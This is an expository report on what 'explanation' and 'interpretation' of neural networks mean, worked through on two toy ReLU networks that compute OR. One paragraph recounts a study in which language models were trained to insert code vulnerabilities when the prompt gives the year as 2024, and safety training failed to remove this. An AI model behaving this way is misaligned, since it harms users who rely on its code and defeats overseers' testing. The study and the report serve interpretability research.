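# Explanation and Interpretation of Neural Networks: What the Terms Mean, Where Feature Attribution Fits, and Whether an Explanation Represents the Model

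## What a neural network computes and what people ask about it

A neural network is a mathematical function, built from many simple functions, that turns one list of numbers into another. If the input encodes a photograph, the output may be a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. For a loan application, it may be a probability of default, and for a passage of text, a probability for each possible next word. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the function until the outputs roughly match a set of examples, so engineers do not choose those numbers by hand. The finished network often works well even though nobody can say why.

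Researchers have therefore worked hard to explain and interpret networks. An explanation of a network answers a why-question or a how-question about its behaviour. An interpretation puts the network, or an explanation of it, into terms that a given person understands. Many researchers use the two words in other ways, and inconsistently. The demand for both comes partly from practical uses. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) mentions networks that help to allocate donor organs, grant credit or optimize bridges. An engineer who understands why a model rejects a bridge design can look for the design's weak point, and a lender who cannot tell how a model reaches its decisions may not notice that it discriminates.

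### Units, layers and activations

The building block of a network is the unit, also called a neuron. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and applies a fixed function $f$ to the total:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the unit's activation. Perhaps the most common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which gives zero for negative inputs and leaves other inputs unchanged: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) use the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The weighted sum plus the bias is 0.87, which ReLU leaves unchanged. With a bias of −0.5, the total would be −0.13 and the activation would be 0.

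In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, the units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units. "Hidden" means only that their activations are neither the input nor the output, and anyone who has the network on their own computer can print these activations.

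Without the bend in ReLU at zero, each unit would just pass on its weighted sum. Two layers would then compute $W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$, which multiplies out to $W'x + b'$, a single layer with different weights. One could replace any number of layers with one table of weights in this way and read off how much each input counts. The bend prevents this, and it also gives networks most of their power, since without it they could compute only a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant.

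### Two small networks

This report uses two networks as examples throughout, both small enough to check by hand. Each has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, which is a weighted sum of the hidden activations.

Network A: $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$

Network B: $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$

Call A's hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ and B's hidden units $g_1$ and $g_2$, in the order in which they stand in the formulas. For the four inputs made of 0s and 1s, the values are these:

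| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | A: $h_1$ | A: $h_2$ | A: output $h_1 - h_2$ | B: $g_1$ | B: $g_2$ | B: output $g_1 + g_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both networks compute logical OR on these inputs, so the output is 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Their hidden activations differ, though. A produces the same pair of activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), while B produces different pairs for those two inputs but the same pair for (1, 0) and (1, 1). The outputs match on the four rows but can differ on other inputs. At (0.5, 0.5), A gives 1 and B gives 0.5.

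OR needs no hidden layer. A single unit that outputs 1 whenever $x_1 + x_2$ is above zero computes it. Jurafsky and Martin use the same two hidden units as network A to build a harder function, exclusive or (XOR), whose output is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Their network has a weight of −2 on the second hidden unit where A has −1. (Their output also passes through a ReLU, which changes nothing on the four inputs.) Changing this one weight out of six turns OR into XOR, but somebody who looked at that weight alone could not tell which of the two functions the network computes.

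### Training, and why readable weights still puzzle people

The weights of A and B come from a pen and paper. In a real network they come from training. The engineers choose an architecture (how many layers and units, and which function $f$) and collect examples, each a pair of an input $x_i$ and a correct output $y_i$. They also choose a loss function $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far the network's output $\Phi(x_i)$ lies from $y_i$. Training tries to make the average loss over the $m$ examples small:

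$$\widehat{\mathcal{R}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}(\Phi(x_i), y_i)$$

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the output and computes, for every weight and bias, how the average loss would change if that number rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the whole process repeats many times.

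If the training examples are the four rows of OR and the loss is squared error, networks A and B both have an average loss of exactly zero. They also have the same architecture. If gradient descent arrived at either network, it would stay there, because no small step could improve on a perfect fit. The data, the loss and the architecture together therefore do not determine what the hidden units do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, when they write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

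A trained network can be hard to understand even though its weights are there to read, partly because even modest networks have millions of them. Having fewer weights would not remove the difficulty. Petersen and Zech attribute it to the repeated interplay of weighted sums and non-linear functions, which often leaves a network a black box even to people who know every weight and bias. In a ReLU network, for example, each unit is either on (it passes its total along) or off (it gives zero) for a given input. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the whole network is just a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, which anyone can read. A different input can switch some units and produce a different weighted sum. Petersen and Zech show that deep networks can have exponentially more of these linear pieces than shallow ones.

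Individual weights are also less informative than they look, because different weights can give the same function. For example, since $\text{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, we can double the weights and the bias that feed $h_1$ in network A and halve the weight on $h_1$ in the output without changing the network's output for any input. The activations of $h_1$ change from 0, 1, 1 and 2 to 0, 2, 2 and 4, so claims about $h_1$ should not depend on its activation being 2 rather than 4.

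Barez and colleagues argue that good behaviour on a test set is not enough, because two models that give the same outputs on a test may compute them differently, one by a robust rule and the other by a shortcut that fails on new inputs. In an extreme case they recount from 2024, Hubinger and others trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester who tried only prompts from 2023 would have seen nothing wrong, just as a tester who tried only 0s and 1s could not tell A from B.

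### Four questions about a network

In philosophy of science, the explanandum is the thing that needs explaining, and the explanans is what somebody offers to explain it. People who ask for "an explanation" of a network can have at least four different questions in mind, and an explanans that answers one may be useless for another.

The explanandum (the thing to be explained) is often a single output. For example, someone may ask why the network turned down a particular loan application, or why network A gives 1 for the input (1, 1). A popular explanans (the thing that explains it) is a set of attribution scores, one number for each part of the input. Barez and colleagues grant that attribution methods indicate which parts of the input influence an output, but add that these methods do not necessarily show how the network processes those parts.

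Sometimes a person wants to know why the network gave one output rather than another, so the thing to be explained is a difference. It can be a difference between two possible outputs for the same input (why "wolf" and not "dog"?) or between the outputs for two inputs (why was she refused a loan when he got one?). In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) present DeepLIFT, an attribution method based on comparing two inputs. The user picks a reference input, and the method accounts for the difference between the actual output and the output for the reference. They advise users to choose the reference by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For images of handwritten digits, they use an input of all zeros, because that is the background. For DNA sequences, they use the expected frequencies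 of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

The choice of reference can determine whether there is any difference in output to explain. For the input (1, 1), network A outputs 1, which differs by 1 from its output of 0 for the reference (0, 0). If the reference is (1, 0) instead, there is no difference to explain because the network outputs 1 for both.

A researcher may instead want to know how the network does its task in general. The explanandum is then an ability that covers many inputs, including ones nobody has tried. Someone can know why A gives 1 for (1, 1) without knowing how A computes OR. Researchers who ask this general question often look for circuits. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that they credit with a particular task; *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also requires it to be the minimal part responsible. In practice, researchers tend not to separate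 the general question from the question about one output. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for finding circuits in language models trace how the model produces one specific token (a word or piece of a word), and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace and summarize.

People also ask what an internal unit stands for, which is separate from why-questions and how-questions. The answer does not by itself explain any output, but people often need it to make sense of a circuit. Barez and colleagues give the example of a unit that clearly stands for "blue". Its activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and when researchers change the activation by hand, the model's outputs move towards or away from blue things. Many units instead respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which researchers call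 polysemanticity.

One response is to look for patterns across many units instead of studying single units. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express the activations as combinations of a few patterns from a large set, and these patterns are often easier to name. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cautions that the same activations can be decomposed in more than one way.

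Even in a toy network, the question is hard to answer. The name "both inputs are on" fits $h_2$ in the table, where it is above zero only for (1, 1), but $h_2$ is also 1 for the input (2, 0). We can't determine from the weights whether the name was wrong or was right only for the inputs people cared about.

### Post hoc explanation and mechanistic interpretability

A post hoc explanation is made after a network has been trained, without changing the network. DeepLIFT produces explanations of this kind. The alternative is to build part of the explanation into the network. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, the computation must pass through a layer of concepts that the designers chose beforehand. Barez and colleagues note that the designers traditionally need a complete list of concepts in advance, and that accuracy often suffers when the list leaves out something the task requires.

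Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour (the explanandum) by its internal variables and the computations that connect them (the explanans). Barez and colleagues set two conditions for such work. It must study the model's internals, not just its inputs and outputs, and it must support causal claims by intervening on those internals. In network A, for example, holding $h_2$ at zero raises the output for (1, 1) from 1 to 2 and leaves the other three outputs unchanged. This is better evidence about what $h_2$ does than the observation that $h_2$ is active for (1, 1), because a unit can be active without affecting the output. By the same standard, a method that finds information in the activations is mechanistic only once researchers use that information to change the network's behaviour.

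*Unboxing the Black Box* defines mechanistic interpretability more strictly, as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that humans can understand. Nobody knows in advance whether every network can be translated this way. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description" and that many researchers rely instead on working assumptions: activations encode the state of internal variables, successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and the circuits together implement algorithms that people can to some degree describe. The last assumption is the strongest, and Barez and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that some meaningful computations may have no faithful description in natural language.

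Researchers may use an intervention to establish that one component of a language model retrieves facts about Paris, and still not know whether that component is sufficient for the behaviour or produces it jointly with others.

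## How machine-learning researchers use the two words

Machine-learning researchers have tried for about a decade to agree on what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean, with little success. Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that papers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and he concluded that it covered several distinct ideas. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) found that some papers with "explainability" in the title were about interpretability, and vice versa. Even the specialists who wrote the survey had trouble following the literature. The definitions differ partly because researchers wanted them for different purposes.

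### Transparent models and explained black boxes

Lipton splits interpretability into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc interpretability, which concerns anything else people can learn from a trained model. He questions the common claim that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

Transparency has three forms. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether we know that it will converge and that there is only one solution for it to find. Network A is simulatable, and it is also decomposable because $h_1$ adds up the inputs and $h_2$ measures how far the total exceeds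 1. But training on the four rows of OR is not algorithmically transparent, since networks A and B both fit them perfectly and gradient descent could stop at either.

By these definitions, the claim about linear models is true in one sense and doubtful in the others. Researchers can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution. But nobody can work through a linear model with a huge number of inputs in their head, and heavily engineered inputs make a linear model hard to decompose. Even readable weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. He adds that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

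Lipton counts written explanations, pictures of what a model has learned, heatmaps of the input regions that most influence one output, and similar cases ("this tumour looks a lot like these others") as post hoc interpretability. None of them has to reveal how the model works. Lipton points out that people who explain their own decisions offer only this kind of information, and that the process behind a decision may differ from the process behind the explanation. He uses "interpretation" and "explanation" almost interchangeably for all of these.

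In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes nearly the same distinction, but uses a different word for each side. She wants courts, hospitals and lenders to stop relying on black boxes. She describes an interpretable model as usually one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to somebody or respects known facts about its domain. For example, a designer might require that the output never falls when a certain input rises. Rudin doesn't offer an all-purpose definition, because a constraint that helps in one domain may not help in another.

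For "explanation", Rudin reports the most common usage of the time: a second model, built afterwards, that should reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. She thinks this usage is misleading. Imagine a model that predicts whether somebody will be arrested after leaving prison, and that uses age and criminal history but not race. Since age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a second model could match the predictions fairly well with a rule that predicts an arrest because the person is black. This would be a decent guide to the model's outputs and a false account of how the model reaches them. Rudin suggests calling such things "summaries of predictions" or "trends". (She also argues that any explanation of a black box must be partly wrong, which is a separate claim.)

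### Definitions that depend on an audience

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted to make interpretability testable. They draw on a dictionary to define it as the ability to explain a system to a person, or to present it "in understandable terms". Under this definition, explaining a system is one way of interpreting it. But "explain" still needs defining, and they concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive".

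Doshi-Velez and Kim propose using experiments to give the words a concrete meaning. In the most demanding kind, experts use the explanation in their real work, and researchers measure whether, for example, doctors make better diagnoses. A less demanding kind gives ordinary people a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. The least demanding kind involves no people and measures a stand-in, such as how few features a model uses. It is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in, but it may also suit a method that is still immature, or a case where experiments on people would be unethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that not every system needs to be interpretable. A machine that sorts letters by postal code doesn't, because people have studied the problem well enough to trust the result. People need interpretability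 when the formal problem leaves something out, for example because nobody can write down everything that "fair" means for a loan.

Other researchers use "interpretation" for knowledge about the world. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, define interpretable machine learning as the use of models for "the extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data." Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem, so a patient, a doctor and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model. They judge interpretations by three standards:

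- Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data.
- Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures the relationships that the model has learned.
- Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives its audience insight into the problem.

Rudin, by contrast, uses "explanation" to mean an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works. The difference matters in a case Lipton recounts, where a model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" correctly describes the model. It also describes a real pattern in the data, because doctors had treated the patients with asthma more aggressively. Murdoch and colleagues could accept the statement as an interpretation, since they say that interpretable machine learning generally describes non-causal relationships. But a hospital that used the model to decide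 who needs urgent care would give asthma patients less of the treatment that had kept their risk low.

A later review, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023), widens the definition to include any human-understandable insight into the data, the model or its outputs. This definition excludes very little of data analysis.

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Broniatowski (2021) uses the two words for distinct mental representations. An interpretation relates a model's output to the system's purpose and the user's goals and values. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced the output, regardless of what the output means to anyone. In his example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected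 irregular fuel flow, and the driver's interpretation is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

Broniatowski draws on psychological research suggesting that people store both a precise version of what they see and a simple "gist", and rely on the gist to make decisions. For example, someone planning a day at the beach turns a precise probability of rain into "essentially no chance of rain", while an engineer fixing the forecasting model needs the detail. Because people also differ in how much technical detail they can use, he recommends different outputs for different users.

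### Explaining a decision and explaining a network

The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes the two words differently. An interpretation is "the mapping of an abstract concept", such as a class that the network predicts, into "a domain that the human can make sense of", such as images or text. An explanation is the collection of features in that domain that contributed to one decision. A heatmap over the pixels of a photograph is an explanation in this sense.

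To interpret a class, they construct a prototype, an input that the network assigns to the class as strongly as possible. The simplest version solves

$$\max_{x}\; \log p(\omega_c \mid x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$$

where $p(\omega_c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $\omega_c$, and the last term favours inputs close to zero, more strongly the larger $\lambda$ is. We can try this on the two OR networks by putting the plain output in place of the log probability and setting $\lambda$ to 0.5. The prototype for network A is then (0.5, 0.5). For network B it is (−1, 1), where the output is 2. Neither is an input that anyone had in mind for OR. Montavon and colleagues report a similar problem with images, where prototypes of this kind often look unnatural, and they recommend replacing the last term with one that favours inputs resembling the data. If only the four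 OR inputs count as realistic, the three inputs with output 1 tie for first place in both networks.

Montavon and colleagues say that by "understanding" they mean grasping what the network does as a black box, not how it works inside. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, include the inner workings. They wanted common standards for a scattered literature, so they judge every explanation on two scales, interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it describes the system's internals simply enough for the user to understand, in a vocabulary that is meaningful to them. It is complete if it describes the system's operation accurately, and more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

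The two goals conflict. Gilpin and colleagues consider a list of all the weights and operations in a network a complete explanation. But for ResNet, a popular image classifier, that list would include about 50 million weights and about 10 billion operations for a single image, which is too much for a person to follow. The researchers consider it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limitations those people can't understand, so they want explanations that users can make more detailed, even if that makes them harder to read.

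They also distinguish explanations of processing (why does this input lead to that output?) from explanations of representation (what information does the network contain?). They treat "explainable" as the stronger word. An explainable system must be interpretable, and people must also be able to audit it and get relevant answers to their questions about it. Under Broniatowski's definitions, however, someone can have an explanation without an interpretation, as when a mechanic reads out a fault code that means nothing to the driver.

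### From heatmaps to circuits

Gilpin and colleagues recount that researchers were already extracting decision trees from shallow neural networks in the 1990s. Heatmaps became a popular tool for deep image classifiers in the 2010s, and the literature grew quickly. In early 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim found more than 20,000 publications on interpretability in machine learning from the previous five years. Much of this work explained a network by its inputs and outputs, so Montavon and colleagues could set "mechanistic or algorithmic understanding" aside in a sentence.

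Mechanistic interpretability has since become a field with its own name. Davies and Khakzar, in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), compare this change to the cognitive revolution in twentieth-century psychology, when many psychologists turned from studying behaviour alone to studying the mental representations behind it. In their subtitle, "From Explaining Behavior to Interpreting Representations and Algorithms", they use "explaining" for behaviour and "interpreting" for the inside of the network, whereas Broniatowski uses "explanation" for the inside.

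The new name brought new ambiguities. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of "mechanistic":

- The narrow technical use requires a claim about causes.
- The broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals.
- The narrow cultural use refers to a particular movement of researchers.
- The broad cultural use takes in the whole field of interpretability.

They trace the confusion to a divide between two communities. Researchers in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language) already had an interpretability community when a separate one formed alongside it under the "mechanistic" label. The older community later adopted the label too. A reader who sees "mechanistic" in a paper therefore can't be sure whether it describes the method or the community the researchers belong to.

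By 2025 the term had spread well beyond one group. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Recent surveys also tend to define the term more strictly. Barez and colleagues follow the narrow technical use, requiring interventions on a model's internals. *Unboxing the Black Box* goes further and requires algorithms that humans can understand, so its definition again depends on the audience.

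### What a technical standard adds

In September 2025 the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability and interpretability. They acknowledge in the introduction that the terminology is inconsistent, and they adopt "explainability" as the umbrella term so that organizations can use the guidance whichever word a regulation contains. They define an AI system as having explainability if its properties allow a particular audience to understand "the reasons for the system's behaviour". They add in a note that methods for explainability include those that only enable interpretations. Doshi-Velez and Kim instead treated explaining as a part of interpretability.

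ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft also defines "explanation" and "interpretation". An explanation is the result of expressing a rationale or justification in a way that people can understand. An interpretation is the result of a person understanding a rationale or justification, with or without an explanation. The system or its makers therefore supply the explanation, and the user forms the interpretation.

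In the draft, a rationale for a decision identifies causes that affected it, while a justification only has to be sufficient for choosing the decision, whatever the actual causes were. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, although her low income would have been reason enough. "Her income is too low" is then a justification but not a rationale. Under the draft, either can be the basis of an explanation.

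The law may require more. Broniatowski quotes Regulation B, the US rule under which a lender that refuses credit must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that cited the applicant's income when the model didn't use it would have given an explanation in the draft's sense but would still have broken the rule.

### Three objects under eight definitions

Network A illustrates the differences. For the input (1, 1), a heatmap might give each input a score of 0.5. A decision tree fitted to the network might check $x_1$ first and output 1 if it is 1, and otherwise check $x_2$ and output its value. A circuit diagram would show both inputs feeding $h_1$ and $h_2$, with $h_2$ cancelling any part of the total above 1.

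| | Heatmap | Decision tree fitted to the network | Circuit diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Post hoc interpretation | Post hoc interpretation of the network; a small tree is itself transparent | Adds transparency if every part makes intuitive sense |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Makes one decision interpretable if people understand it | Makes general patterns interpretable if people understand it | Makes the network interpretable if people understand it |
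| Montavon and colleagues | Explanation | Interpretation of a class, if the inputs are readable | Not an explanation |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Explanation of processing, readable but incomplete | Explanation of processing, more complete as the tree grows | Explanation of processing, and of representation if it labels the units |
| Rudin | "Explanation" in common usage, but a very incomplete one | "Explanation" in common usage; better called a summary of predictions | Neither a second model nor an interpretable one |
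| Murdoch and colleagues | Interpretation if it gives insight into the domain | Interpretation if it gives insight into the domain | Interpretation only if it reveals a relationship in the data |
| Broniatowski | Partial explanation at most; an interpretation once a user relates it to a purpose | Describes the tree's mechanism and not the network's | Explanation |
| ISO/IEC | Feature-based explanation | Post hoc explanation of the whole model | Explanation if its audience understands it |

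Lipton, Montavon, Gilpin and Rudin and their colleagues discuss heatmaps directly, and Gilpin and colleagues also discuss fitted trees. Most of the other entries apply a definition to an object that the definition's authors may not have had in mind, so some are debatable. Murdoch and colleagues might well accept more circuits than the table suggests, since their criterion of descriptive accuracy concerns whatever relationships the model has learned.

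For Montavon and colleagues, a heatmap is the standard example of an explanation, and a circuit diagram is outside their subject. Broniatowski's definition of an explanation fits a circuit diagram but fits a heatmap poorly, because a heatmap does not describe a mechanism.

### Which disagreements are only about words

We can test whether a dispute is verbal by replacing the disputed word with each side's definition and checking whether the two sides still disagree. The dispute over heatmaps mostly disappears under this test. Everyone can accept that a heatmap marks influential features without describing the computation, and Montavon and colleagues say they don't try to describe it. The test gives a similar result for a printout of all the weights. Gilpin and colleagues call the printout a perfectly complete explanation, while under ISO/IEC's draft it is not an explanation if nobody can understand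 it. Both sides would still agree that the printout is accurate and unreadable.

Other disagreements remain after the test. Murdoch and colleagues describe a frequent trade-off, in which simple models are easier to describe accurately but may predict less well on complex data. Rudin calls the belief in a necessary trade-off a myth. In a large project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. She also reports that a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use and that is computed from over 130 factors.

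This is good evidence for structured data with meaningful features, and Rudin limits her main claim to such data. Murdoch and colleagues have images in mind when they say that complicated models predict better, so they and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. Rudin also claims that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Her examples from criminal justice and power grids don't show whether this is true of a network that writes text, which would have to be tested.

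A second real disagreement is about what a fitted model can show about the network it imitates. The decision tree for OR matches networks A and B on all four inputs. It does not use $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 1, which is roughly how B works, since $g_2$ stays at zero in those cases. Network A instead adds the two inputs. The tree therefore describes B's computation fairly well and A's poorly, but comparing outputs on the four inputs cannot reveal this difference.

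The same problem arose in public over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Gilpin and colleagues cite the journalists' investigation as having found COMPAS racially biased. Rudin and Gilpin could both be right, because a score can treat groups unequally without taking race as an input. Whether COMPAS uses race depends on its computation, which is proprietary.

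## What philosophers mean by explanation, and interpretation as a step beyond it

The modern debate about explanation in the philosophy of science began in the late 1940s, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that people who devise special definitions of "explanation" for neural networks are redoing work that philosophers have already done. They apply four established accounts of explanation to networks as they would to any other phenomenon. Their main example is an 18-layer network that rates breast density, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms.

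### Four accounts of explanation

On every account, an explanation has an explanandum (what is to be explained), an explanans (what explains it) and some process that connects them. The accounts differ in what the explanans must contain and how it must connect to the explanandum. In this example, the explanandum is the fact that network A outputs 1 for the input (1, 1).

On Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive-nomological account, an explanation is a sound deductive argument that needs at least one law among its premises ("nomological" means to do with laws). For example, a steel ball moves across a table because magnets attract all ferrous metals and somebody has put a magnet near the ball. For network A, the argument would be:

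1. For every input, A outputs $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$.
2. The input was (1, 1).
3. Therefore the output was $\text{ReLU}(2) - \text{ReLU}(1) = 2 - 1 = 1$.

The first premise serves as the law. For the mammogram network, Erasmus and colleagues would replace this premise with a list of all the weights and connections, plus the rule that the network assigns each image to the most probable class.

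Hempel's inductive-statistical account covers events that are only probable given the explanans, which contains a statistical law and facts about the case. A doctor might explain a patient's breast cancer by her mutated BRCA1 gene and the higher risk among people with that mutation. The account fits network A poorly because nothing random happens between the input and the output. Erasmus and colleagues instead use it to explain the accuracy of a network's outputs by the training procedure and the data. The mammogram network, for instance, was trained on 41,479 images, and its classifications into four categories then matched those of experts on 77% of the test images.

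To write such an explanation for network A, we have to pretend that A came from training. Suppose that 95% of networks with this architecture, trained on the four rows of OR, output 1 for (1, 1). If A is one of these trained networks, it was very likely to output 1. This gives a reason to expect the output, but it doesn't mention any hidden units.

Wesley Salmon's 1984 causal-mechanical account explains an event by its place in the causal structure of the world. A causal process, such as a sound wave, carries its own structure continuously through space and time. In a causal interaction, processes meet and change. Noise cancellation, for example, happens because one sound wave interferes with another of opposite phase. For network A running on a computer, the explanation would be that signals of strength 1 travelled from both inputs to both hidden units. They combined to give 2 at $h_1$ and,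 because of the bias of −1, only 1 at $h_2$. The signals from the hidden units then met at the output, where the one from $h_2$ was subtracted from the one from $h_1$, leaving 1.

The new mechanists, a more recent group of philosophers, explain a phenomenon by the entities and activities that regularly produce it, with no gaps between the starting conditions and the end. In protein synthesis, the entities include ribosomes and messenger RNA, and one activity is the RNA binding to the ribosome. In network A, the entities are the inputs and units, and the activities are multiplying, adding and setting negative values to zero. The starting condition is the input (1, 1), and the end is an output of 1. The output is 1 because $h_1$ adds up the inputs, $h_2$ computes how far the total exceeds 1, and the output unit subtracts this excess from the total. This explanation resembles the causal-mechanical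 one, but it also gives each unit a role that stays the same for other inputs.

Mechanists can describe a network at several levels, from its overall inputs and outputs down to the chip's circuitry. Erasmus and colleagues prefer the level of units and connections, and see no need to go lower unless somebody finds that a classification depends on the hardware.

### Why complexity does not rule out explanation

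Erasmus and colleagues argue that both deductions are explanations, even though the one for network A takes three lines and the one for the mammogram network would fill many volumes. Their "indefeasibility thesis" is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable.

They defend the thesis for each account of explanation in turn. If we replace a law with several more detailed laws that together entail it, the argument gets longer but the conclusion still follows. We could, for example, split the first premise about network A into a separate statement for each unit. New statistical facts may change the probability of the explanandum, but the argument is still inductive. Similarly, a mechanism is still a mechanism if we add more parts to it.

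The longer explanation may still be worse than the short one. Erasmus and colleagues even allow irrelevant premises. If somebody explains why salt dissolved and adds that a magician had put a spell on it, the explanation gets much worse but remains an explanation. They admit that their standard lets in many bad explanations. But they reject the view that a mechanism is its own explanation, whether or not anybody has described it. On that view, every network would be explainable simply because it exists, and they don't think this is what people want when they ask for explainable AI.

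In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya accepts the thesis for all four accounts but argues that it fails for a fifth, Philip Kitcher's unificationist account. On this account, scientists explain by deriving many kinds of phenomena from a few patterns of argument, as Newton's laws cover planets, tides and projectiles. The mammogram network instead uses a huge number of premises (its weights) to derive conclusions about breast tissue alone. Prasetya concludes that such networks are not explainable in Kitcher's sense.

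Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that unification is a virtue of whole theories, so a derivation from a poorly unified theory is still an explanation, though a less impressive one. A strict unificationist could reject this and count only derivations from the theory that unifies best. Both sides agree that people should ask in what sense AI systems are explainable, rather than whether they are.

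### Having an explanation and understanding it

Complexity does make networks harder to understand. Erasmus and colleagues draw on recent philosophy to claim that understanding a phenomenon requires having an explanation of it, but that the explanation is not enough because understanding also depends on the person. Philosophers disagree about what the person must contribute. Henk de Regt says that scientists must find the theory intelligible, so that they can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. Others say that the person must "grasp" the explanation.

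It follows that people must be able to explain something to understand it, but they can explain it without understanding it. Suppose a student works through the deduction for network A with a calculator. She has a correct explanation of the output for (1, 1), but she may not know the output for (3, 4) until she calculates again. Someone who understands the network sees at once that the output is still 1, because $h_2$ takes away everything above 1.

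Erasmus and colleagues think that more complex networks are harder to understand, but not less explainable. They therefore reject the common belief that accurate AI systems are less explainable, and look for ways to make the explanations we already have easier to understand.

### Interpreting an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues write that "interpretation is something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable," and that the result is another explanation. On this view, when people talk about interpreting a network, they mean interpreting some explanation that involves it. Doshi-Velez and Kim put the two in the opposite order, defining interpretability partly as the ability to explain.

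An interpretation is total if it changes every part of the explanation, including the explanandum. In the paper's example, an explanation mentions a variable $v$ throughout, and somebody finds out that $v$ stands for tissue that looks white on a mammogram. Replacing $v$ with that description everywhere gives a new explanation of a new and more meaningful claim. Similarly, if the inputs to network A record whether the front and back doors of a shop are open, "the output is 1 because both inputs are 1" might become "the alarm is ringing because both doors are open."

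A partial interpretation leaves part of the explanation unchanged, usually the explanandum. For example, we can keep the question of why A's output is 1 but replace the formula with "the inputs add up to 2, and the network subtracts whatever exceeds 1." We could also keep the premises and the conclusion and look for a shorter proof that connects them.

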